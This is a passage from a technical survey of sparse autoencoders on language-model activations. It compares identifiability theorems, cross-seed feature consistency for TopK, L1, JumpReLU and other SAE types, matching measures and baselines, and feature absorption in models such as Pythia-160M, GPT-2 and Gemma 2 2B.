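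No small change to latent 1 lowers the loss. The two reconstruction errors are (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). They cancel in the decoder's gradient, and both are perpendicular to the decoder column, so the encoder's gradient is also zero. Latent 2 never activates, so it receives no gradient either. An SAE with one latent for each feature would have zero loss.

The loss stays at 1 if we turn latent 1 to any other direction between the two features, with its encoder row and decoder column both equal to the unit vector in that direction. The gradient is zero there too, so two seeds could stop at different directions with the same loss.

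Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. They divide the features into groups, at least one with two or more members, and assign each group to a latent. If some encoder can produce this assignment, there is a point with positive loss where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss while the assignment stays the same. The theorem doesn't establish how often training ends at these points. Reinitialising inactive latents can help training escape them. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, doing so after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss.

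The simplified loss is a good approximation only when features are extremely rare. If there are n features, each active with probability at most p, the error of the approximation is at most (np)² times the largest possible loss on one input. If all features are equally common, np is the average number active at once. When np is 1 or more, the bound is at least as large as the maximum loss, so it gives no information. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, with 1,000 features each active 1% of the time, np is 10. On that benchmark, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, despite having 16,000 latents, and a ReLU SAE recovered none. So even if many solutions have low loss, TopK training may not usually find the bad ones.

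### When the true features are the best solution

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE without offsets whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and assumes that no two true features have a positive cosine similarity. As the probability of a feature being active goes to zero, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss. If the number of latents equals the number of features, it is the only dictionary that does so, apart from reorderings.

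When only feature i is active, latent i returns that feature's coefficient exactly. Every other latent receives a zero or negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. When several features are active, the negative interference also reduces the coefficients that should be positive.

When the three atoms at 120 degrees are combined with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE encodes the resulting vector as 0.3, 0 and 0. The vector's only nonnegative two-sparse code is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Solving for the code would find it, but the SAE's one-pass encoder does not.

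The assumption about angles is also restrictive, because at most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can have no positive cosine similarity between any pair. The theorem therefore covers at most 1,536 features in 768 dimensions, well below the 4,096 atoms in the SAEs on Pythia-160M.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features to be active at once and doesn't assume the number of features is known. Its identifiability theorem requires a constant number of active features per input, coefficients that are not too small on average, and cosine similarities between features that go to zero as the problem grows. It also limits how often features appear together. For every pair of features i and j, the share of inputs containing i that also contain j must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. Any other dictionary that meets the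 same conditions must then contain nearly the same directions, or split some of them into several atoms whose nonnegative combinations give back the original directions.

For 4,096 features, 1/√n is about 1.6%. If 40 features were active at a time and all combinations were equally likely, the share of a feature's samples that also contain any given partner would be about 1%. That leaves little room for features that tend to appear together. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active per input, recovery fell sharply as the largest such share approached 1/√n, which is about 6% for 256 features.

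Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of training finds the features from random starting weights. The theorems on alternating minimization give no such guarantee for overcomplete dictionaries. Every latent has a fixed negative offset, so it responds only to inputs that match its current direction unusually well. Each update moves the latent towards a weighted sum of these inputs, and rescaling keeps its encoder row at length one. With enough latents, each feature has at least one latent that converges to it.

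The proof assumes that the feature directions are Gaussian and that all features are about equally common. It also makes the SAE's output so small that each latent learns independently of the others. Many latents can then learn the same feature. In ordinary training, once a latent represents a feature, the remaining reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it. Chen and colleagues' simulations with this interaction needed far fewer latents, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

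### What the L1 objective rules out

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies which dictionaries can be local minima of the L1 objective with nonnegative coefficients, without making assumptions about how the data arose. Dorrell solves for the codes exactly, so the analysis does not account for the limits of a one-pass encoder.

Suppose two atoms have cosine similarity c and each is sometimes inactive. Let m₂ be the average of z₂ over all samples. Dorrell's condition requires that the range of z₂/m₂ on the samples where atom 1 is inactive include 1 − c, and that the same hold with the atoms exchanged. Independent sparse features meet this condition easily, because while one is inactive the other still varies from zero to well above its average.

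The condition always fails when the dependence is one-way, so that atom 1 appears only when atom 2 does. Whenever atom 2 is inactive, z₁ = 0, so the condition requires 1 − c = 0, which is true only if the two atoms are identical. The dictionary that contains both features separately is therefore not a local minimum, and seeds that all minimise the objective could agree on a dictionary that lacks a true feature.

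Dorrell also shows that the L1 problem has a convex reformulation if the dictionary is wide enough, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The dictionary needs N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N activation vectors, or 500,500 atoms for only 1,000 vectors.

### Where the theorems conflict

The theorems reach different conclusions largely because they allow different numbers of latents and active features.

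| Result | Latents | Active features per input | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | as many as true atoms | at most k, with k known | one dictionary, if the round trip holds |
| Nelson and colleagues | equal in both runs | no true features assumed | nearly equal atoms and codes as error vanishes |
| Tang and colleagues | more than true features | usually none or one | some zero-loss solutions recover nothing |
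| Cui and colleagues | as many as true features | none or one, in the limit | one dictionary and exact codes |
| Chen and colleagues | any number | a constant number, rarely the same pair | one set of directions, possibly split |

Song and colleagues' claim that perfect SAEs must agree is compatible with Tang and colleagues' solutions that recover nothing. They seem to conflict because the SAE is allowed more active latents than there are active features. The SAE with atoms a, b and c, for example, uses two latents for an input with one active feature. If we allow only one active latent, zero loss forces some atom to lie along each true feature, which rules out this wrong solution. The SAE also needs its third latent, because two nonnegative latents could not have reconstructed both features with these rotated atoms.

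Chen and colleagues allow extra latents and still get a unique answer by restricting which alternative dictionaries they consider. In the same example, latent b is never active without latent a, so 100% of b's samples contain a. Their limit on co-occurrence excludes this solution, although the reconstruction loss doesn't penalise it.

Cui and colleagues need almost every input to have at most one active feature because they define recovery as getting the correct coefficients on every input, and interference between any two active features can make those coefficients wrong. Chen and colleagues don't need this condition because they require only the correct directions, and training can average out the interference over many inputs. An SAE could therefore learn the right directions and still give many inputs the wrong coefficients.

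Nelson and colleagues require nearly perfect reconstruction, which conflicts with the one-pass encoder when atoms appear alongside many others. But their condition on supports can be met with few such partners. For example, two supports of 40 atoms that share only atom i give it 78 partners, and an encoder row in 768 dimensions can be perpendicular to all of them. A one-pass SAE can therefore meet every condition of the theorem in principle, but only if the atoms that appear with any given atom span fewer than 768 dimensions.

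## How much do autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree?

The answer depends on the SAEs and on how we compare them. Paulo and Belrose found that two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs on the same model. We can't compare these numbers directly, because the first is a share of features and the second is a mean similarity.

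### Measures of agreement

To compare two dictionaries, we start with the cosine similarity between every atom in one and every atom in the other. Suppose each dictionary has two atoms, with these similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we pair the closest atoms first, a₁ goes with b₁ and a₂ is left with b₂, for a total of 1.0. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total without trying every possibility, but its running time grows as K³. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, matching two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

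Nearest-neighbour matching takes less compute than one-to-one matching. It matches each atom to the closest atom in the other dictionary, even if that atom already has a match. In the example, a₁ and a₂ are both matched to b₁, and the mean similarity is 0.85 instead of 0.8. The nearest-neighbour mean is never lower than the one-to-one mean, and it can hide duplicates. If one run has learned the same direction five times and the other has learned it once, all five copies are matched to the same atom.

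For SAEs on language models, the choice of matching rule has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same proportion of shared features with either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that the two rules counted as matched, and the overlap was 98% of the combined set.

Once we have the pairs, we can average their similarities or count how many exceed a threshold, usually 0.7. These summaries can rank methods differently. Suppose we train two SAEs with method P and two with method Q, each with five atoms, and get these matched similarities:

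| Method | Matched similarities | Mean | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Q | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.20 | 0.64 | 80% |

P has the higher mean, but Q has more pairs above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, P would be higher on both measures. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a fairly loose match, since the two atoms are about 46 degrees apart and only about half of one atom's squared length lies along the other.

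Even unrelated dictionaries have some similarity, so scores should be compared with a baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, uses the mean matched similarity of two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. This baseline depends heavily on the dimension. For 16 atoms in eight dimensions, it is about 0.6 by the rough calculation above. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the closest random atom to a given atom typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. A score of 0.6 is no better than chance in the small case but four times the baseline in the large one.

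Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports a nearest-neighbour score of 0.73 for TopK SAEs on a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. That is 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline is about 0.30. But *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found similarities within 1.5% of the random baseline in experiments with limited computing power, even though the reconstruction error appeared to have converged.

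These measures compare atoms, but two runs can have similar atoms and still use them on different inputs. To check this, we can relabel one run's latents according to the matching and compare which latents are active on each token. If one run activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a token and the other activates 1, 2, 5 and 6, they share two of the six latents active in either run, an overlap of one third. We can also measure the correlation between the coefficients of matched latents over many inputs.

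SAEs can score clearly lower on codes than on atoms. In synthetic data with 3,072 true atoms in 768 dimensions, *Beyond SAEs* found that both ReLU and TopK SAEs recovered the atoms with an average similarity of 0.98. Their codes had an average correlation with the true coefficients of only 0.83 for ReLU and 0.86 for TopK. Most of the evidence on language models concerns atoms, so it may understate how much the codes differ.

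### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They matched the SAEs twice, once by their encoder rows and once by their decoder atoms, because the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder but the two can diverge during training. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both similarities are at least 0.7. By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their features.

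EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% for what appears to be the same setup and criterion, so the exact percentage depends on more than the definition. According to the post, EleutherAI chose the 0.7 threshold because it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

The similarities between matched latents form a high and a low cluster, which means that many of the unshared features are not similar to their matched counterparts. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents where the two matchings agreed on the counterpart and 0.33 where they disagreed.

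Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and counted the latents that had no counterpart in any other run. The unmatched share fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. If every latent had the same 42% chance of being matched in each new run, independently of the others, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore reappear often and others almost never. A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart, however many runs were added.

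The SAEs on Llama 3 8B that shared only 30% of their features had about 131,000 latents. The low overlap could be due to the larger SAEs as well as the larger model, because in Pythia-160M the overlap also fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or k. It rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. Overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early and final layers.

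Many of the unshared features still seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but some unshared features also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the model used its description to predict activations with 86.5% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have no latent for the citation pattern, unless the matching missed one.

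### Average similarity and agreement of explanations

Song and colleagues measured the mean matched similarity for seven types of SAE. They trained each type on activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. For layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they used 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents and two seeds.

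For each type, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest agreement between runs. The table gives the results for five types. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and a Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from the size of its coefficient.

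| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranked first on both models. JumpReLU did nearly as badly as the standard SAE on Pythia but matched BatchTopK on Gemma, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders agreed more across seeds than Paulo and Belrose's did, and the choice of measure explains only part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose's two groups of latents had average similarities of 0.72 and 0.33, so their overall mean is below Song and colleagues' 0.82. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, a different part of the model, and k = 20, the value that gave the highest agreement.

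To test whether similar atoms have similar meanings, Song and colleagues generated a description of each latent from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. A language model then rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues grouped the pairs of latents by cosine similarity and averaged the ratings of 20 pairs from each group.

| Cosine similarity | Number of pairs | Mean rating |
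|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The ratings rise steadily with similarity, so latents with more similar atoms appear to respond to more similar things. But the top group contains 83% of all pairs and extends well below 0.7, so these results don't show whether 0.7 is the right threshold. Some pairs below 0.7 have nearly the same description. In one pair from the 0.34–0.58 group, both latents responded to the word "yellow" and their descriptions were rated 9, but a threshold of 0.7 would count the pair as unmatched.

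### How often each feature comes back

With only two runs, we can't distinguish a feature that usually reappears from one that matched by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The fraction of runs with a match is an estimate of the feature's reappearance probability.

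The mean was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

They also trained other types of SAE on the same layer. The explained variance in the table is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

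| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
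| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, a larger k made TopK SAEs less consistent. Wider SAEs were often less consistent too, but not always. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell at all three layers they tested.

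The stable features also have a larger effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Measures that count every feature equally therefore give unstable features more weight than their effect on the model justifies.

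As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of similarity thresholds, so the SAE architecture and the matching rule alone do not explain the high rates for the trained model.

### The conflict over architecture

Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most consistent type across seeds and standard L1 SAEs the least, but Gerasimov and colleagues found L1 SAEs by far the most stable. Paulo and Belrose also report that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. They suspect that TopK training has more local minima because the code changes abruptly when one latent displaces another from the k largest. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, though with fewer latents.

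The studies use different measures, but this can't easily explain the conflict. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had a mean similarity of 0.474 on Pythia-160M, so at most 68% of its pairs can have been above 0.7. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 81% of the features in an L1 SAE reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so at least 77% must have had a match in an average run. The exact threshold doesn't matter much either, since L1 SAEs were the most stable at every threshold they tried. Nearest-neighbour matching could have inflated their figure if the L1 SAEs contained many duplicates, but they compare it with one-to-one matching only for their main TopK setup.

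Dead latents, which never or almost never activate, are a more likely cause. A latent that never activates gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it can keep its random initial direction and match latents in other runs no better than chance. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had more dead and rarely active latents than their TopK SAE, and its similarity scores were most often near zero. If its live latents had a mean similarity of 0.82, as in the TopK SAE, and its dead ones had a mean of 0.15, about half of all latents would have to be dead to bring the overall mean down to 0.47.

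Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to help reconstruct what the active latents missed. Few latents in their L1 SAEs can have stayed at random directions, because those latents would have counted as unstable, and only 0.3–0.6% did. Their result therefore mostly describes latents that the SAE uses, while Song and colleagues' mean also includes latents that the SAE hardly uses.

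One remedy is to leave dead latents out of the comparison. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if its encoder row and decoder atom have a cosine similarity above 0.1. In the SAEs it studied, most latents were far above or below this cutoff, so the exact value hardly mattered. The filtered score measures agreement only among live latents, so an SAE could score well with only a few of them. Papers that use this filter should therefore report the number of live latents along with the score.

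Song and colleagues' choice of settings may also have affected their results. On Pythia-160M, the best k was the smallest they tried and the best L1 penalty was the largest, so even sparser SAEs of either type might have agreed more. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the best settings were inside the range tried for both types, and TopK still led by 0.79 to 0.57.

When settings are chosen for the highest agreement, the SAEs can also differ in sparsity and reconstruction quality. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, the L1 SAE with 62 active latents is much more stable than the TopK SAE with 64, but it explains less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). A fairer comparison is between the L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32, which explain almost the same amount. Only 0.6% of the L1 SAE's features are unstable, against 5.3% for the TopK SAE, though the L1 SAE uses nearly three times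 as many active latents. JumpReLU also has fewer unstable features than TopK when both explain 0.902 of the variance. Differences in reconstruction quality alone therefore don't explain why TopK is less stable on GPT-2.

In the later version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their experiments. They also limit their claim about TopK to agreement between runs, as they measure it, and do not call it the best type of SAE overall.

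The base model is another possible cause. Both studies that favour L1 compared the architectures on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between those two models, which shows how much the model and training setup can change a result.

Synthetic data also give different winners. In Song and colleagues' small experiment, described earlier, TopK recovered the true atoms much better than the standard SAE. *Beyond SAEs* tested both types on larger dictionaries in 768 dimensions. With all atoms equally common, the average similarity to the true atoms was as follows:

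| True atoms | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

These scores measure how closely each run recovers the true atoms, and two runs that are both close to the true atoms must also be close to each other. The winners may differ because the researchers generated their data differently. Every sample in Song and colleagues' experiment had exactly three active atoms, which suits a TopK SAE with k = 3. In the larger experiment, the number of active atoms varied around an average of 60, while TopK always used 60.

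So far, neither L1 nor TopK SAEs have proved more consistent in general. L1 SAEs seem more consistent on GPT-2 when few latents are dead, while TopK SAEs are more consistent on average in Song and colleagues' setup, where the standard SAE leaves many latents nearly unused. A direct test would be to train both types on the same models, match their reconstruction quality, and report agreement between seeds with and without dead latents.

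### When runs share their starting weights

Comparisons with a random baseline assume that the SAEs started from independent weights. As Paulo and Belrose note, the Gemma Scope SAEs all share one seed, so the close matches between them would probably be weaker with independent seeds.

If two SAEs have the same size and start from the same weights, every atom has a perfect match before training begins. Dead latents, which never activate, can keep that match throughout training. They would then raise the agreement between the two SAEs, although they lower it between independent runs.

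The same problem may affect methods designed to make SAEs more consistent. Archetypal SAEs, which restrict atoms to mixtures of data points, have a reputation for stability across seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the improvement to shared initialization rather than the restriction. For SAEs with shared starting weights, a better control than a random dictionary is to retrain the same SAEs from independent weights and measure how much of the agreement remains.

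## Do language-model activations meet the conditions?

The theorems make assumptions about the true dictionary, but for a language model we can inspect only the dictionaries that SAEs learn. We could infer the true dictionary's properties from a learned one only if we already knew that the SAE had found the right atoms, which is what we wanted to use the theorems to show.

### What a learned dictionary can reveal

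A learned dictionary can have a lower or higher coherence than the true one, so we can't infer the true dictionary's coherence from it. If two true atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.99, an SAE may use a single atom for both, which can make the learned dictionary's coherence lower. If two true atoms p and c are perpendicular but the SAE learns p and (p + c)/√2, the learned pair has a cosine similarity of 0.71.

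Good interpretability scores don't show that language-model activations meet the conditions. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values but that still score close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

Some evidence avoids the circularity. Arithmetic on d, K and k applies to every dictionary of a given size. If an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, they are nearly sparse in at least one dictionary, though an inaccurate SAE doesn't rule this out. Facts about language also provide evidence. The word "short" always starts with S, so if a model has one feature for the word and another for the letter, the first should never be active without the second. Nelson and colleagues' theorem about agreement between runs applies to two learned SAEs, so we can test its conditions on them directly.

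### The limits for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have d = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40. A generic dictionary of this size has a spark of 769, so every code with up to 384 active atoms is unique. At least without noise, k = 40 is well within this limit.

The coherence condition, by contrast, fails at k = 40 for every dictionary of this size. By the Welch bound, μ is at least 0.033, so the guarantee stops at k = 15 even for the best possible dictionary. With random atoms, the closest of the 8.4 million pairs typically has a similarity of about 0.19, which lowers the guarantee to k = 3. Covering k = 40 would require μ below 1/79, which no more than 875 atoms in 768 dimensions can achieve.

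Random atoms satisfy the RIP closely enough for some theorems but not others. Nelson and colleagues' theorem applies to the atoms in the union of two supports, of which there are up to 80. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, a standard estimate from random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of their inner-product matrix between about 0.46 and 1.75, so δ is about 0.75. This is below 1, as the theorem requires, but above the 0.41 limit below which L1 minimisation is guaranteed to recover the code, and well above the 0.1 that Agarwal and colleagues assume. Learned dictionaries seem to be less well conditioned than random ones, since the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 was 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.098 on synthetic data.

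Several convergence theorems also limit k to about √d, which is 28 here. Many SAEs exceed this limit. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) set k to about a tenth of the model's dimension, which is above √d whenever d is more than 100. For Gemma 2 2B, they used k = 230. But the experimenter chooses k, and the number of features actually active on a token could be smaller or larger.

These limits assume that the activations use all 768 dimensions. If the activations in some layer lay in a 384-dimensional subspace, the spark could be at most 385, so codes would be unique only up to k = 192, and the coherence guarantee would hold only up to k = 10.

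### Are there enough samples?

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem would require about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples for K supports arranged in a circle, but Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens (about 5 × 10⁸).

This comparison settles little, because the larger number covers the worst case and may be far from necessary.

We can get a crude lower limit by counting unknowns. With atoms of length one, a dictionary has K(d − 1) free numbers. Each sample adds d equations and k unknown coefficients. The equations can pin down the dictionary only if

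N(d − k) ≥ K(d − 1),

which gives N ≥ 4,316. The number of samples that we really need lies somewhere between a few thousand and 5 × 10¹⁰¹, and 512 million is far above the lower end.

A more basic mismatch with the data is that the proofs of these theorems recover a support's subspace from at least k samples with exactly that support. If each token's 40 atoms were chosen at random from 4,096, the chance that any two of the 512 million tokens shared a support would be less than 10⁻⁷⁹. Real features recur together, so some supports may repeat, but 40 tokens with exactly the same 40 active features must be rare in varied text.

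Theorems that assume random codes don't require repeated supports. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of K² log K samples, or about 140 million if we ignore constants. By that standard, current training sets are large enough, at least for features that appear often.

### Sparsity and unexplained error

The uniqueness theorems assume that k-sparse codes reproduce the data exactly or almost exactly. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to length one, and their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166. The typical error is therefore √0.166, or about 41% of the vector's length.

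At this error level, the worst-case guarantee for a fixed dictionary is too weak to show that two codes of the same vector share any atoms. With ε = 0.41 and δ₂ₖ = 0.75, the bound 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) allows the two codes to be up to 1.6 apart. Each code has a length of about 0.9, so two codes with no atoms in common would be only about 1.3 apart.

A large error doesn't prove that activations aren't sparse, though. On synthetic data that were exactly 40-sparse, the same type of SAE had an error of 0.447, much higher than on Pythia. Almost all of that error came from the SAE's restriction to nonnegative coefficients and a single encoder pass, because the error nearly vanished with signed coefficients and the five-step encoder described earlier.

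The five-step encoder is a better test because it can find the codes when they exist. On Pythia, it reduced the error by only about a sixth, from 0.179 to 0.148, so the one-pass encoder is not the main source of the error on real activations. The remaining error could come from features missing from the dictionary, tokens with more than 40 active features, poor optimisation, or parts of the activations that aren't sparse in any dictionary. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small. Allowing more active latents reduces the error slowly, and Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2 still left about 10% of the variance unexplained at k = 80.

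Current SAEs therefore violate the condition by a wide margin. It is still unknown whether activations would be exactly sparse in some much larger dictionary.

### Atoms that point in opposite directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that nonnegative coefficients split some concepts in two. If a model represents male and female as opposite ends of one axis, an SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs an atom for each end. They trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients and keep the k largest in absolute value. One latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

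In experiments on four models, signed coefficients usually improved the reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, however, Nelson and colleagues found a slightly larger error with signed coefficients, 0.177 against 0.166. They suggest that differences in the training procedure explain the conflict. It is still unclear how much of the activations consists of two-sided axes.

Opposite pairs do occur among dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scores each latent by how close its encoder and decoder weights are to the reverse of another latent's. Dorrell cites earlier experiments in which such pairs disappeared once the SAE allowed negative coefficients. Dorrell also derives, in a model of a single variable, that the best nonnegative SAE uses one latent if the variable is zero more than half the time and two latents with opposite atoms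 if the variable is denser.

A pair of exactly opposite atoms violates the spark and coherence conditions as written, but merging the pair into one signed atom fixes this, as explained earlier. Even if all 4,096 atoms formed such pairs, merging them would leave 2,048 atoms and raise the limit of the coherence guarantee only from k = 15 to at most k = 18. Opposite atoms are therefore not the main reason the guarantee fails.

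### Common and rare features

Most of the convergence theorems assume that all atoms are about equally common. Features of language can't be, because a feature for words that start with S is active far more often than one for the word "short".

Ruetz and Schnass allow unequal frequencies, but they require on the order of 1/π³ samples per iteration, where π is the frequency of the rarest atom. If we ignore constants, that is a million samples when the rarest atom is active on 1% of tokens. When it is active on one token in 100,000, the requirement is 10¹⁵ samples, far more than the 512 million tokens above. They expect that on the order of 1/π^(3/2) samples would be enough, which would reduce the second number to about 30 million.

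Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tested unequal frequencies on synthetic data. They generated 100,000 samples, each with five active atoms from a set of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. The most common atom had about 250 times the sampling weight of the rarest. The average similarity between the learned and true atoms was 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.81 for an SAE trained to learn common atoms first, so the data contained much more information than the ordinary SAE extracted. The experiment had no control with equal frequencies, so we can't tell how much of the ordinary SAE's failure comes from rarity.

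An SAE may also have too few atoms to represent every rare feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such an SAE can still recover the most common features. They assume that the activations have exact sparse codes in a well-conditioned dictionary, that every activation uses the same number of atoms, that the coefficients vary freely, and that no atom's presence makes another's almost certain. Under these assumptions, if an SAE with m atoms has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every dictionary atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

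The guarantee is weak when there are many rare features. If the frequency of the ith most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α > 1, the number of atoms the guarantee covers is of order m^(1 − 1/α). Ignoring constants, for m = 4,096 that is about 64 atoms when α = 2 and 4 when α = 1.2. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share, and they expect a stronger theorem is possible.

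### Features that imply other features

The uniqueness theorems require supports that isolate each atom. Hierarchies violate this condition because a specific feature never appears without its more general parent. As shown earlier for one-way dependence, the data then don't determine the child's direction. If p is the parent's atom and c the child's, we can replace c by c + t p for any t and change the parent's coefficient from z_p to z_p − t z_c. If the two coefficients are always equal when the child is active, setting t = 1 makes the parent's coefficient zero on those inputs, so a single atom along p + c replaces the two atoms there.

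*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. The paper demonstrates it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with coefficient 1 when active, and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then made one feature (the child), active on 5% of inputs, appear only together with another (the parent), active on 25%. The parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's atom became a mixture of the two features. This lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 without making the reconstruction less accurate.

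Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE is active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent specific to that word is active instead. The second latent's atom has a similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is on its own tokens, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

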